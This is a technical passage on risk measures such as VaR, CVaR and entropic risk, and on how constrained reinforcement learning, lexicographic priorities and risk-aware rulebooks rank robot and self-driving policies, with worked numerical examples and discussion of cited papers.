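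The repair cost exceeds 0 in 10% of runs and exceeds 1 in 2%, so its VaR at 95% is 1. CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of runs, made up of the 2% that cost 10 and another 3% that cost 1, so it is $(0.02 \times 10 + 0.03 \times 1)/0.05 = 4.6$.

Entropic risk is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta Z}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

This is the log-sum-exp formula from the smooth maximum, with probability-weighted outcomes in place of constraints. A small $\theta$ gives nearly the mean, and a large $\theta$ gives nearly the worst case.

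| Measure | Risk of the repair cost | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.28 | None |
| Worst case | 10 | None |
| VaR at 95% | 1 | Subadditivity |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 4.6 | None |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.1$ | 0.42 | Homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 1$ | 6.09 | Homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 3.11 | Monotonicity |

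### How the common measures fail

Mean plus two standard deviations can give a higher score to a loss that is never worse, even though it looks like a sensible safety margin. For example, a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance is never worse than a certain loss of 1. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so it scores $0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, while the certain loss scores 1. Raising the good outcome from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 0.5, because it adds 0.5 to the mean but takes 1 off the deviation term.

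A smaller multiplier doesn't fix this. If the loss is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is 0.3, and adding even half of it to the mean gives a score of 1.05. For any positive multiplier, a loss that is 1 with high enough probability, and 0 otherwise, scores above 1.

The fault also appears in the recursion. In the three-state robot, driving fast from Cool leads with equal probability to Hot, which has a risk of 1.25, or Done, which has a risk of 0. With mean plus two standard deviations as $\rho$, Cool's score is $0.8 \times (0.625 + 2 \times 0.625) = 1.5$. If Done's risk also rose to 1.25, Cool's score would fall to $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$.

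Adding the variance instead of the standard deviation causes the same problem. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the same disturbances. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, so a robot that minimises it picks the second controller, even though its cost is higher under one disturbance and equal under the others. The paper's table also lists mean-variance as breaking translation invariance. This is a mistake, because adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

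VaR is monotone, but it does not measure how severe the losses in the tail are. In another of their examples, a controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a rival has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At a tail fraction of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the rival. CVaR over the same fraction is about 2.7 for the first and more than six billion for the rival.

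VaR also violates subadditivity. If two independent hazards each have a 4% chance per run of causing a loss of 1, each has a VaR of 0 at the 95% level, because 4% is less than 5%. At least one of them occurs in $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$ of runs, so the VaR of their sum is 1, which exceeds the sum of their VaRs. CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 0.8 for each hazard and 1.03 for their sum, which is below the combined 1.6.

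This affects the limits on failure probability used so far, because $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le 0$ is equivalent to $\mathbb{P}(Z > 0) \le \alpha$. A robot can meet a 5% limit on each of two hazards but fail the same limit on the two together.

Entropic risk is monotone and translation invariant. At $\theta = 1$, it is 0.62 for a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Doubling the loss more than doubles the risk, to 1.43, so positive homogeneity fails. Subadditivity also fails, because the doubled loss is the sum of two identical losses. For independent losses, the entropic risk of the sum equals the sum of the entropic risks.

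### The case for the axioms in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a deposit from a robot's owner before the robot may operate. The deposit is $\rho(Z)$, the agency's measure of the uncertain costs of crashes, repairs and delays. If one robot can never cost more than another, it would be absurd to require a larger deposit from the first robot's owner. A guaranteed extra cost of 100 should add 100 to the deposit. They justify subadditivity by arguing that one robot may make up for another's failure.

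They add two axioms. Losses with the same distribution must have the same risk, and if two losses always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their risks. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs over different tail fractions. The two extremes are expected loss, with a tail of 100%, and the worst case.

A coherent measure can also be interpreted as the largest expected loss over a set of alternative probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original does. In the repair example, the one with the largest expected loss raises the probability of the 10-unit repair from 0.02 to 0.4 and assigns the remaining 0.6 to the 1-unit repair, so the expected loss is $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1 = 4.6$. CVaR therefore also gives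 a designer some protection against errors in the robot's probabilities. Monotonicity is obvious in this form, because raising a loss can't lower any of the expectations.

The deposit makes sense only if all costs are measured in money, as Majumdar and Pavone assume from the start. Many designers will resist putting a price on an injured visitor. The assumption does settle the exchange rates between constraints, but designers then have to argue about the prices instead.

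Positive homogeneity is harder to defend than they suggest. They argue that multiplying all the costs by a constant only changes the units. But entropic risk also handles a change of units consistently if the designer converts $\theta$ along with the losses, for example from "per euro" to "per euro cent". The axiom also covers a real tenfold increase in harm, and a designer may reasonably consider a loss of 10,000 euros more than ten times as bad as a loss of 1,000.

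Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt subadditivity for low-level control. A humanoid's cost may combine the tilt of its torso with an error in the direction of its gaze. The robot cannot do one of these tasks without the other, so diversifying between them has no clear meaning. *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) objects to subadditivity because a bank merger can create extra risk and force the deposit insurer to pay out more. Two robots carrying a heavy load together could likewise pull each other down a staircase, an accident neither would have alone. Subadditivity compares the risk of the sum of two given losses with the risks of the separate losses, so it does not rule out extra risk when joining the robots changes the losses.

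VaR also has practical advantages, since it needs less data than CVaR and engineers can check it by counting how often the loss exceeds it. Even so, the Basel Committee changed its banking guidelines in 2014 to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk, as Majumdar and Pavone report. None of these objections to VaR concerns monotonicity, the axiom that comparisons between controllers rely on most.

### Merging constraints before or after measuring risk

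With several constraints, the designer must also decide whether to merge the losses before or after measuring their risk. Suppose the robot has a collision in 10% of runs and overheats in a different 10%, with a loss of 1 each time. Over the worst 20% of runs, the CVaR of the collision loss is $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, and so is the CVaR of the overheating loss, so taking the larger of the two gives 0.5. If the designer instead merges the losses first, by assigning a loss of 1 to any run with a failure, the CVaR is 1 because 20% of runs have a failure. The robot therefore meets a risk limit of 0.6 if the designer measures each loss separately, but exceeds it if the designer merges them first.

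The discrepancy always has this direction. The largest loss is at least as large as each separate loss in every outcome, so for any monotone measure

$$\rho\big(\max_i Z_i\big) \ge \max_i \rho(Z_i).$$

Limiting the risk of the worst violation therefore limits the risk of every constraint, but limiting each constraint's risk does not hold the risk of the worst violation to the same limit. The largest of $m$ non-negative losses is at most their sum, so if $\rho$ is coherent, the risk of the largest is at most $\sum_i \rho(Z_i)$, which is at most $m$ times the largest separate risk. The robot's two failures reach this bound, since $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. To guarantee 0.6 for "any failure" without knowing how the failures overlap, the designer would have to limit each CVaR to 0.3.

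VaR has no such bound. At a tail fraction of 15%, each failure has a VaR of 0 but "any failure" has a VaR of 1, so no multiple of the individual VaRs can bound the VaR of "any failure".

The overlap between collisions and overheating determines where the CVaR of "any failure" falls between the bounds. It is 0.5 if the two always occur in the same runs and 0.95 if they are independent. The order of merging and measuring can also change a ranking. A second controller that only ever collides, in 15% of runs, has a CVaR of 0.75 in either order. It looks worse than the first robot when the designer measures before merging, but if the first robot's failures are independent, it looks better when the designer merges first. Merging first is the right order for a specification about having any accident.

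### Risk measures in the constraints of learning algorithms

An expected cost is easy to learn because it is a sum of expected costs at each step. CVaR of the total has no such decomposition, but it has a useful alternative formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-t,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

For the repair cost, the best threshold is $t = 1$, and the formula gives $1 + 20 \times 0.02 \times 9 = 4.6$. Once the threshold is fixed, we only need to compute an expectation.

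*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) applies this idea to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of the possible losses, with weights that never decrease as the losses get worse. CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is a spectral measure with weight 0 on the best 95% and weight 20 on the rest. Averaging the mean and that CVaR gives another spectral measure, which is 2.44 for the repair cost. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this same class of measures.

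The algorithm has two levels. The inner level improves the policy for given thresholds. Because $\max(Z-t, 0)$ depends on the whole run, the policy's state must include the cost accumulated so far. The outer level learns a probability distribution over candidate thresholds, since following a gradient could end in a merely local optimum. The paper proves convergence to an optimal policy and claims to be the first to do so for constraints of this kind. The proof requires that there are finitely many states, actions and candidate thresholds, and that some policy satisfies the constraints.

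In simulations with wheeled and legged robots, the algorithm earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the cost limits. These tests do not meet the conditions of the proof, because they use neural networks and, for a fair comparison with other methods, leave the accumulated cost out of the policy's state.

Two of the competing methods show how an approximation can undo the choice of measure. One, WCSAC-Dist, averages the risks of separate states, and it exceeded its cost limits in the wheeled-robot tasks. The paper attributes this to the averaging, which can greatly understate risk, as the loading-dock example shows. One run in 20 starts at the dock and the rest start at the pharmacy. CVaR over the worst 5% is 1 for runs from the dock and 0 for runs from the pharmacy, so the average is 0.05. When all runs are taken together, the worst 5% are those from the dock, so the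 CVaR is 1.

Another method, SDAC, computes CVaR from the mean and standard deviation as if the total cost were normally distributed. For the worst 5%, the formula is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations, which gives the repair cost a score of 3.2 instead of 4.6. The formula is also not monotone, since it scores a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance at 1.53, higher than a guaranteed loss of 1. Neither problem arises when costs are normally distributed, but collision counts rarely follow a normal distribution.

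Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, put a wider family of measures into the constraints. For losses, an optimized certainty equivalent has the form

$$\rho(Z) = \min_t \big\{ t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)] \big\},$$

where $g$ is a penalty function. Choosing $g(x) = \max(x,0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $g(x) = (e^{\theta x}-1)/\theta$ gives entropic risk. If $g$ never decreases, the measure is monotone: a larger loss cannot lower the expression for any $t$, so it cannot lower the minimum.

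Mortensen and Talebi include mean-variance in this family, although they define the family so that every member is monotone. This is consistent only if mean-variance is modified. Mean plus variance corresponds to the penalty $x + x^2$, which decreases for $x$ below $-0.5$. If we make the penalty constant below that point, Majumdar and Pavone's two controllers both score 3.375, and the wrong preference disappears.

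Lee and colleagues apply the measure to the cost of single steps instead of the total cost of a run. The uncertain outcome is the cost of a step picked at random from a random run, with discount weights that favour early steps. With fixed thresholds, each constraint becomes a limit on the expected total of a modified cost, so any standard learning algorithm can train the policy. However, the measure doesn't reflect whether harm is concentrated in a few runs.

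In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, controller A had ten collisions in each of 10 runs, and controller B had one in each of 100 runs. If every run has 100 steps and all steps count equally, both controllers collide in 0.1% of steps, and both have a CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 1% of steps. But the CVaR of collisions per run, over the worst 1% of runs, is 10 for A and 1 for B.

Lee and colleagues' convergence claim is weaker than that of the spectral-risk algorithm but doesn't require finitely many states. Their method trains a policy for the current thresholds and penalty weights, adjusts the thresholds and weights by a small gradient step, and repeats. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with a sufficiently accurate policy solver, it reaches an approximately stationary point, which may not be optimal. With noisy gradients, their bound on the number of adjustments grows with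 the inverse eighth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance can multiply the bound by 256. They also prove that penalties can replace the constraints without loss if some policy satisfies every constraint strictly throughout a region of thresholds around the best ones, but in practice nobody knows this region in advance.

The experiments compared the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, run here without constraints. They used four simulated navigation tasks with noise added to the actions.

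| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The zeros are impressive, but each is an average over only ten episodes. If the episodes are independent, seeing no violations in ten is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 26% of episodes. In the Button task, the reward also fell by almost 90%.

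These tasks also don't show any advantage of CVaR over an expected cost. Their constraint variable is 0 or 1, so if a fraction $p$ of steps violates the constraint, the CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of steps is $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting the CVaR to some $c$ below 1 is therefore the same as requiring $p \le \alpha c$, which is a limit on expected cost with a stricter threshold. The method's speed-limit tasks are more informative because speed varies continuously. In those tasks, the learned threshold settled at the upper quantile of the robot's speed, as the CVaR formula predicts, and the robot moved more cautiously than one trained without a constraint.

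The choice of measure also affects how much data learning takes. Mortensen and Talebi study the step-by-step recursion with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. They prove that an algorithm can learn optimal values and policies to a given accuracy, from a number of samples fixed in advance, only if the penalty is finite for every possible loss. The worst case fails this condition because its penalty is infinite once the loss exceeds the threshold. Intuitively, a hazard with a probability of one in a million determines the worst case but has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 samples. CVaR is learnable, but the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the tail fraction, so moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% should take about 25 times as many.

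## Ranking actions and policies when constraints disagree

If a designer keeps the constraints separate instead of merging them within each step, every candidate has a list of risks, one for each constraint. An action's list contains its action risks, and a policy's list contains the risks of a whole run. Suppose the delivery robot has three policies.

| Policy | Collision risk | Overheating risk |
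|---|---|---|
| Stop-start | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Smooth | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Stop-start driving brakes for every visitor, which prevents collisions but heats the motor. Smooth driving keeps the motor cool and hits more trolleys.

One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on every constraint. Moderate, for example, dominates a policy with risks (0.13, 0.35). Dominance needs no weights or common units and assumes only that less risk is better. But it doesn't rank any of the pairs in the table.

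Dominance ranks fewer pairs of candidates as the number of constraints grows. If the risks are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two candidates dominates the other is $2 \times (1/2)^m$ for $m$ constraints. That is half of all pairs with two constraints, one pair in 16 with five, and one in 512 with ten. Real risks are rarely independent, but constraints that conflict, as here, leave even more pairs unranked.

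### Four ways to complete the ranking

Suppose the limits are 0.10 for collisions and 0.35 for overheating. Only Moderate meets both.

| Rule | Ranking, safest first |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, collisions count double | Smooth, Moderate, Stop-start |
| Weighted sum, collisions count tenfold | Stop-start, Moderate, Smooth |
| Strict priority to collisions | Stop-start, Moderate, Smooth |
| Worst excess over a limit | Moderate, Smooth, Stop-start |
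| Feasibility first | Moderate, then the other two unranked |

A weighted sum makes any two actions or policies comparable. The weights reflect the judgement of whoever set them, often an engineer who adjusted them until the robot behaved well. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) does something similar in training by adding the constraint to the reward as a penalty.

Strict priority compares candidates on the most important constraint and looks at the next one only if they tie. It ranks every pair of candidates and needs no common units. If avoiding collisions has priority over avoiding overheating, this means that no reduction in overheating, however large, justifies any increase in collisions. Strict priority therefore prefers a collision risk of 0.0400 with an overheating risk of 1 to a collision risk of 0.0401 with an overheating risk of 0, which few designers would endorse.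 Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give learning algorithms for this ordering in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that, unlike setting a limit, it doesn't require the designer to know in advance how much safety is attainable.

A policy's worst excess is its largest value of risk minus limit, which is −0.02 for Moderate, 0.02 for Smooth and 0.05 for Stop-start. Ranking by worst excess depends on the designer's choice of limits and units. If each excess is measured as a share of its limit, Smooth is 20% over and Stop-start only 14% over, so Stop-start ranks above Smooth. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats a similar rule as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent picks the constraint on which that policy does worst. The agent's best policy meets every constraint exactly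 when the value of the game is not negative.

Feasibility first ranks any policy within all the limits above any policy that exceeds one. Whoever set the limits, perhaps a regulator, makes that judgement. Task reward can rank the policies that comply, but the rule doesn't order the rest, as with the UCMDP's limit on action risk. The designer still has to use one of the other three rules to rank those.

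### Rankings that go in circles

A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as safe as B and B is at least as safe as C, A is at least as safe as C. Dominance is transitive. Weighted sums and the worst excess are too, because each gives every candidate one number. Exact strict priority is also transitive, because it orders lists of risks as a dictionary orders words. Feasibility first is transitive if the rankings inside its two groups are.

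*A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (2022) notes that non-transitive preferences may have no best element on some finite menus, but that this problem does not arise if the preferences contain no cycles.

Cycles can appear after a modest change to strict priority. Because exact ties are rare, an engineer might decide to ignore differences in collision risk of up to 0.05. Consider three candidates, with collision risk listed first:

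- A has risks (0.10, 0.3).
- B has risks (0.14, 0.2).
- C has risks (0.18, 0.1).

A and B tie on collisions, so overheating decides between them, and B ranks above A. B and C also tie on collisions, and C ranks above B on overheating. But A and C differ by 0.08 on collisions, which is too much to count as a tie, so A ranks above C. A training loop that accepts every switch to a higher-ranked option could go from A to B to C and back to A forever.

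The cycle appears when a second constraint breaks the near-ties left by the tolerance. *Double Threshold Digraphs* (2017) describes semiorders, in which one option beats another only if their values differ by more than a threshold. A tolerance of this kind cannot cause a cycle on a single scale, because every strict preference goes in the same direction.

Preferring whichever of two candidates is safer on more constraints also fails, because the preferences can form a cycle. Take X = (1, 2, 3), Y = (2, 3, 1) and Z = (3, 1, 2), where lower values are safer. X is safer than Y on the first two constraints, Y is safer than Z on the first and third, and Z is safer than X on the last two. This is the voters' paradox, with constraints in place of voters. Ranking candidates by the number of limits they exceed avoids the cycle, because each candidate's score doesn't depend on the others.

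Skalse and colleagues avoid the tolerance cycle by comparing each action with the best one available instead of comparing actions in pairs. Their filter keeps every action within the tolerance of the best on the first objective, then filters the remaining actions on the second, and so on. Given A, B and C, it keeps A and B and then chooses B. Removing A, which was not chosen, changes the result, because the filter then keeps B and C and chooses C.

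Skalse and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy that is optimal under strict priority if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. The smallest difference in collision risk here is 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.05 is too large. They acknowledge that this threshold usually can't be determined in advance. For larger tolerances, they prove only that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most the tolerance divided by $1-\gamma$. With a tolerance of 0.05, that maximum is 0.25 for $\gamma = 0.8$ and 5 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so a small tolerance at each step can allow a large loss over a run.

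### Clipping at a limit

A fixed limit gives the engineer the same freedom without creating a cycle. Suppose the collision limit is 0.15, and the engineer replaces each collision risk with the amount by which it exceeds the limit, or with zero if it is within the limit. A and B then score 0, and C scores 0.03. B beats A on overheating, and both beat C on collisions, so the ranking is B, A, C.

Comparing excesses works because having the same excess is a transitive relation, unlike being within 0.05 of each other. Each candidate's excess stays the same whatever the engineer compares it with, so strict priority again orders fixed lists of numbers. The drawback is that the ranking can change abruptly at the limit. A candidate with a collision risk of 0.151 ranks below one with a risk of 0.150, however much cooler it keeps the motor, and a small estimation error can reverse their order.

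Learning algorithms used this idea before rulebooks did. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) clips each objective at a threshold and then compares actions on the objectives in strict order of priority, but recommends the method only for problems that tolerate small local imperfections in the policy. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes these absolute thresholds from slack, which is an allowed deviation from the best achievable value, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time.

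*gTLO* (2022) points out that the standard Q-learning update, applied to each objective separately, assumes that the next action will be the best one for that objective alone. Collision risk would then be estimated as if the robot always took the least collision-prone action next. But the robot will take a riskier action that stays within the limit if this keeps the motor cooler, so the estimate is too low. The update has to use the action the robot would actually choose.

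### Risk-aware rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, and a rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. One rule can rank strictly above another, the two can rank equally, or their relative priority can be undefined.

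These rulebooks judged outcomes after the event. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, uses them to choose a policy before anyone knows what the other road users will do. Each rule $i$ has its own risk measure $\rho_i$ and limit $L_i$. If $Z_i^\pi$ is the uncertain violation of the rule under policy $\pi$, the risk and the excess risk are

$$q_i(\pi) = \rho_i(Z_i^\pi), \qquad e_i(\pi) = \max\big(q_i(\pi) - L_i,\; 0\big).$$

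Policy $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ if, for every rule on which $\pi$ has the larger excess, $\pi$ has the smaller excess on some higher-priority rule. It is strictly better if, in addition, $\pi'$ is not at least as good as $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better.

With the limits of 0.10 and 0.35, the robot's excess risks are (0, 0.05) for Stop-start, (0, 0) for Moderate and (0.02, 0) for Smooth. If the collision limit has priority, the ranking is Moderate, Stop-start, Smooth. If neither limit has priority, Moderate still ranks first, but the other two can't be ranked against each other.

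Censi and colleagues proved that this relation is transitive for any finite rulebook. In a short version of the proof, $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$, and $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi''$, but $\pi$ has a larger excess than $\pi''$ on some rule $r$. Among the rules ranked at or above $r$ on which the three policies differ, let $s$ be one with no other such rule above it. No higher rule can compensate for a loss on $s$, so the excess on $s$ cannot fall from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ or from $\pi'$ to $\pi''$. Since the three policies differ on $s$, $\pi$ has a smaller excess there than $\pi''$. The rule $s$ must also rank strictly above $r$, because otherwise the same reasoning would apply to $r$ and contradict the assumption. The smaller excess on $s$ therefore compensates for the loss on $r$, as the definition requires.

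The relation can leave pairs unranked, which Censi and colleagues consider useful. In one of their examples, a car can either pass close to an obstacle or cross the lane boundary to leave more clearance. If the rulebook sets no priority between lane keeping and clearance, the two manoeuvres are unranked and the developers are free to choose between them. They can add a priority later to rank the two.

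In an earlier paper on planned trajectories, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) proves that if some trajectory meets every limit, the optimal trajectories are exactly those that do. The same argument applies to policies. So when the robot can meet all its limits, the rulebook ranks all policies that meet them as equally good, unless the designer adds the task as a low-priority rule with a limit that the robot can't reach, such as a delivery time of zero.

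The paper also proves that, when the risk measures are monotone, an optimal trajectory can have a larger excess than a rival trajectory on one rule only if it has a positive probability of a smaller violation than the rival on some rule that is not lower in priority. A regulator who asks why the car did not choose the rival can therefore get a specific answer.

The ranking still depends on the risk measure. In Wongpiromsarn's driving example, a car approaches pedestrians at 15 metres per second, and the score for violating the collision rule is the square of the impact speed.

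| Manoeuvre | Chance of impact | Expected score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently makes an impact ten times as likely because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. Suppose leaving the lane by a metre exceeds the lane-keeping limit. With the same priorities, the action that ranks first depends on the risk measure and limit used for collisions. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of impact, holding speed ranks first because it violates no other limit. With a stricter limit on that probability, braking to a stop ranks first. With the worst-case measure and a limit of 200, slowing gently ranks first.

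### Searching for an optimal policy

To find an optimal policy, Wongpiromsarn first adds priorities or merges rules until they are in strict order. This can't contradict an existing preference if the merging is done properly. The algorithm then takes one rule at a time and keeps every remaining policy that meets the rule's limit. If none does, it keeps those that exceed the limit by the least.

The search treats the risk calculation as a black box, such as a simulator. A policy is a point in a space of $d$ numbers, and the algorithm divides that space into boxes. It can draw conclusions about a whole box from one evaluation only if risk can't change too quickly. The paper therefore assumes that each risk function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for a known constant $K_i$

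$$|q_i(\pi) - q_i(\pi')| \le K_i\,\|\pi - \pi'\|.$$

For example, suppose the risk at the centre of a box is 0.30, every point in the box is within 0.05 of the centre, and $K_i = 2$. Every policy in the box then has a risk of at least 0.20. With a limit of 0.15, each has an excess of at least 0.05, so the algorithm can discard the box if it has already found a policy with an excess of 0.03. If risk throughout a box is within the limit, the algorithm keeps the box without dividing it further. Otherwise, it halves the widest box that it has neither kept nor discarded, and repeats.

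An engineer can stop the search at any time and get the best policy found so far, with a gap for each rule. The gap is the difference between the best excess found and a lower bound on the excess of all policies still under consideration. Wongpiromsarn proves that the gaps are valid for any computing budget. The gaps shrink to zero as the budget grows if boxes can cover the policy space exactly and the search keeps finding good enough policies inside them.

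The Lipschitz assumption excludes some combinations of rules and risk measures that the definition of a rulebook allows. Suppose a loss is either 0 or 1, and a small change in the policy raises the chance that it is 1 from 4.9% to 5.1%. VaR at 95% jumps from 0 to 1 as that chance passes 5%, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, whereas CVaR over the worst 5% rises only from 0.98 to 1.

### What the experiments tested

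The first experiment has two policy parameters, a known answer and only one rule, so it does not test priorities between rules. The risk function is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12 - x)^2 + (y - x^2)^2$ on a square of side 2. Its slope is at most about 10.31, so 11 is a valid Lipschitz constant. After 900 iterations, the new algorithm had the same gap as a standard branch-and-bound search that also took account of the limit, but it had ruled out unsuitable regions much faster. A 30-by-30 grid search found a policy of similar quality but gave no guarantee.

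In the second, a simulated car merges between two others on a motorway. Eight numbers describe its path. The rules, from most to least important, concern collisions, hard braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. The first three use CVaR, over the worst 5% of 200 simulated scenarios for collisions and the worst 10% for the other two. In some scenarios the other drivers react late, weakly or not at all.

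The algorithm reduced the excess risks from (0, 0.28, 0, 0.6) on the starting path to (0, 0, 0, 0.40) on the final one. It found the final path within 22 milliseconds and finished in about 50, fast enough to replan 20 times a second. These times exclude the roughly 370 risk evaluations it requested, which could mean up to 74,000 simulated merges. According to the paper, a neural network would usually replace the simulator in practice.

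The collision rule did not affect the result. The starting path already met the rule's limit, and the algorithm's bound immediately showed that every path in the search box did too, so the car never had to give up anything to avoid a crash. The tradeoff was between comfort and the braking of the car behind.

The headway rule requires three seconds, but its limit allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of scenarios. A path can therefore count as satisfying the rule even if its headway averages about one second in those scenarios.

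The guarantee is weaker here than in the first experiment. Wongpiromsarn estimates the Lipschitz constants from the steepest changes between sampled pairs of paths, then inflates them. The sample can miss the steepest change, so the bounds could still be wrong. Wongpiromsarn also treats each simulated risk as exact, a limitation the paper acknowledges. 370 evaluations are few for eight dimensions, since halving each range once produces 256 boxes. The final discomfort of 0.40 is the best found, but a better path may exist.

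### The dispute over weights

A designer could use a single weighted score instead of a rulebook, which needs limits, priorities and a specialised search. The score ranks every pair of options, and its rankings never cycle. If the risks are expected totals, their weighted sum is also an expected total, so any standard learning algorithm can minimise it. With weights, the designer must also state the exchange rate between risks openly, whereas strict priority implies an infinite one.

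The usual objection to a weighted score is that it permits trades the designer may want to forbid. If collisions count double, the robot prefers Smooth to Stop-start, accepting three times the collision risk for a cooler motor. Raising the weight increases the penalty for such trades but doesn't prohibit them. For the three policies in the table, any weight above 5 gives the same order as strict priority, but if the designer adds a fourth with risks (0.041, 0.20), the weight must exceed 200 to keep it ranked below Stop-start.

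No score, even one more complicated than a weighted sum, can reproduce strict priority over a continuous range of risks. It would need a separate, non-overlapping interval of values for each collision risk, to leave room for different overheating risks. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more collision risks in a continuous range than there are fractions. Skalse and colleagues make the practical point that there is generally no straightforward way to write a single reward that never favours a less important objective.

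Weighting can also fail to select the only policy that meets the limits. Of the three policies, only Moderate is within both limits, but the collision weight would have to be above 5 for it to beat Smooth and below 2.5 for it to beat Stop-start. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example of a constrained problem whose optimal policy no linear combination of rewards can produce. They address this by including the weights in the robot's state and adjusting them while it operates. In the toy problem, the robot could then alternate between Stop-start and Smooth. An even split averages (0.08, 0.25), which meets both limits and dominates Moderate. This is acceptable only if the limits apply to averages over many runs rather than to each run's policy.

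*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves conditions under which the optimal policy for a weighted reward matches that of the constrained problem. These include that the reward contains no guidance toward the goal and that the designer has identified a suitable parameter. The paper calls this setup impractical because learning without guidance is slow and the parameter is hard to estimate in advance.

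These objections are much weaker when the harms are of similar importance, and the motorway rulebook adds discomfort from acceleration and from curvature with equal weights. For collisions with the cars in front and behind, it uses the larger violation instead. Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank with a positive weighted sum, or with another function that rises whenever either violation does. The maximum does not meet this condition, because it gives violations of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3) the same score. A lower-ranked comfort rule could then lead the controller to choose the second, although the first dominates it.

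## Why a risk ranking can reverse over time

Rulebooks and weighted scores compare policies from one point, usually the start of a run. But a robot also makes choices partway through, when it has more information. If it measures risk by CVaR, it can pick the safer controller in every state it reaches and still have a higher risk, measured from the start, than if it had used either controller throughout. This can happen even with a single constraint and exactly known probabilities.

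Suppose that a run leads with equal chance to state x or state y, where either of two controllers can take over.

| Controller | Loss at x | Loss at y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 | 4 with probability 0.25, otherwise 0 |

The designer uses CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. For controller 2, that half consists of the 25% of outcomes that cost 4 and another 25% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 2 in both states. Controller 2 is therefore safer at x (2 against 2.1), and controller 1 is safer at y (1.9 against 2).

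Seen from the start, a robot that makes these two choices loses 4 with probability 0.125, loses 1.9 with probability 0.5, and otherwise loses nothing. Its CVaR is

$$\frac{0.125 \times 4 + 0.375 \times 1.9}{0.5} = 2.425.$$

Controller 1 used throughout has a CVaR of 2.1, and controller 2 has 2.0.

The ranking reverses because "the worst half" refers to different runs at different times. When the robot chose at y, it considered the worst half of the runs through y. Measured from the start, the worst half of the combined controller's runs contains three quarters of the runs through y and only a quarter of the runs through x. Over the worst three quarters of the runs through y, controller 2's CVaR is $0.25 \times 4 / 0.75 = 1.33$, below controller 1's 1.9.

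### Static and nested risk

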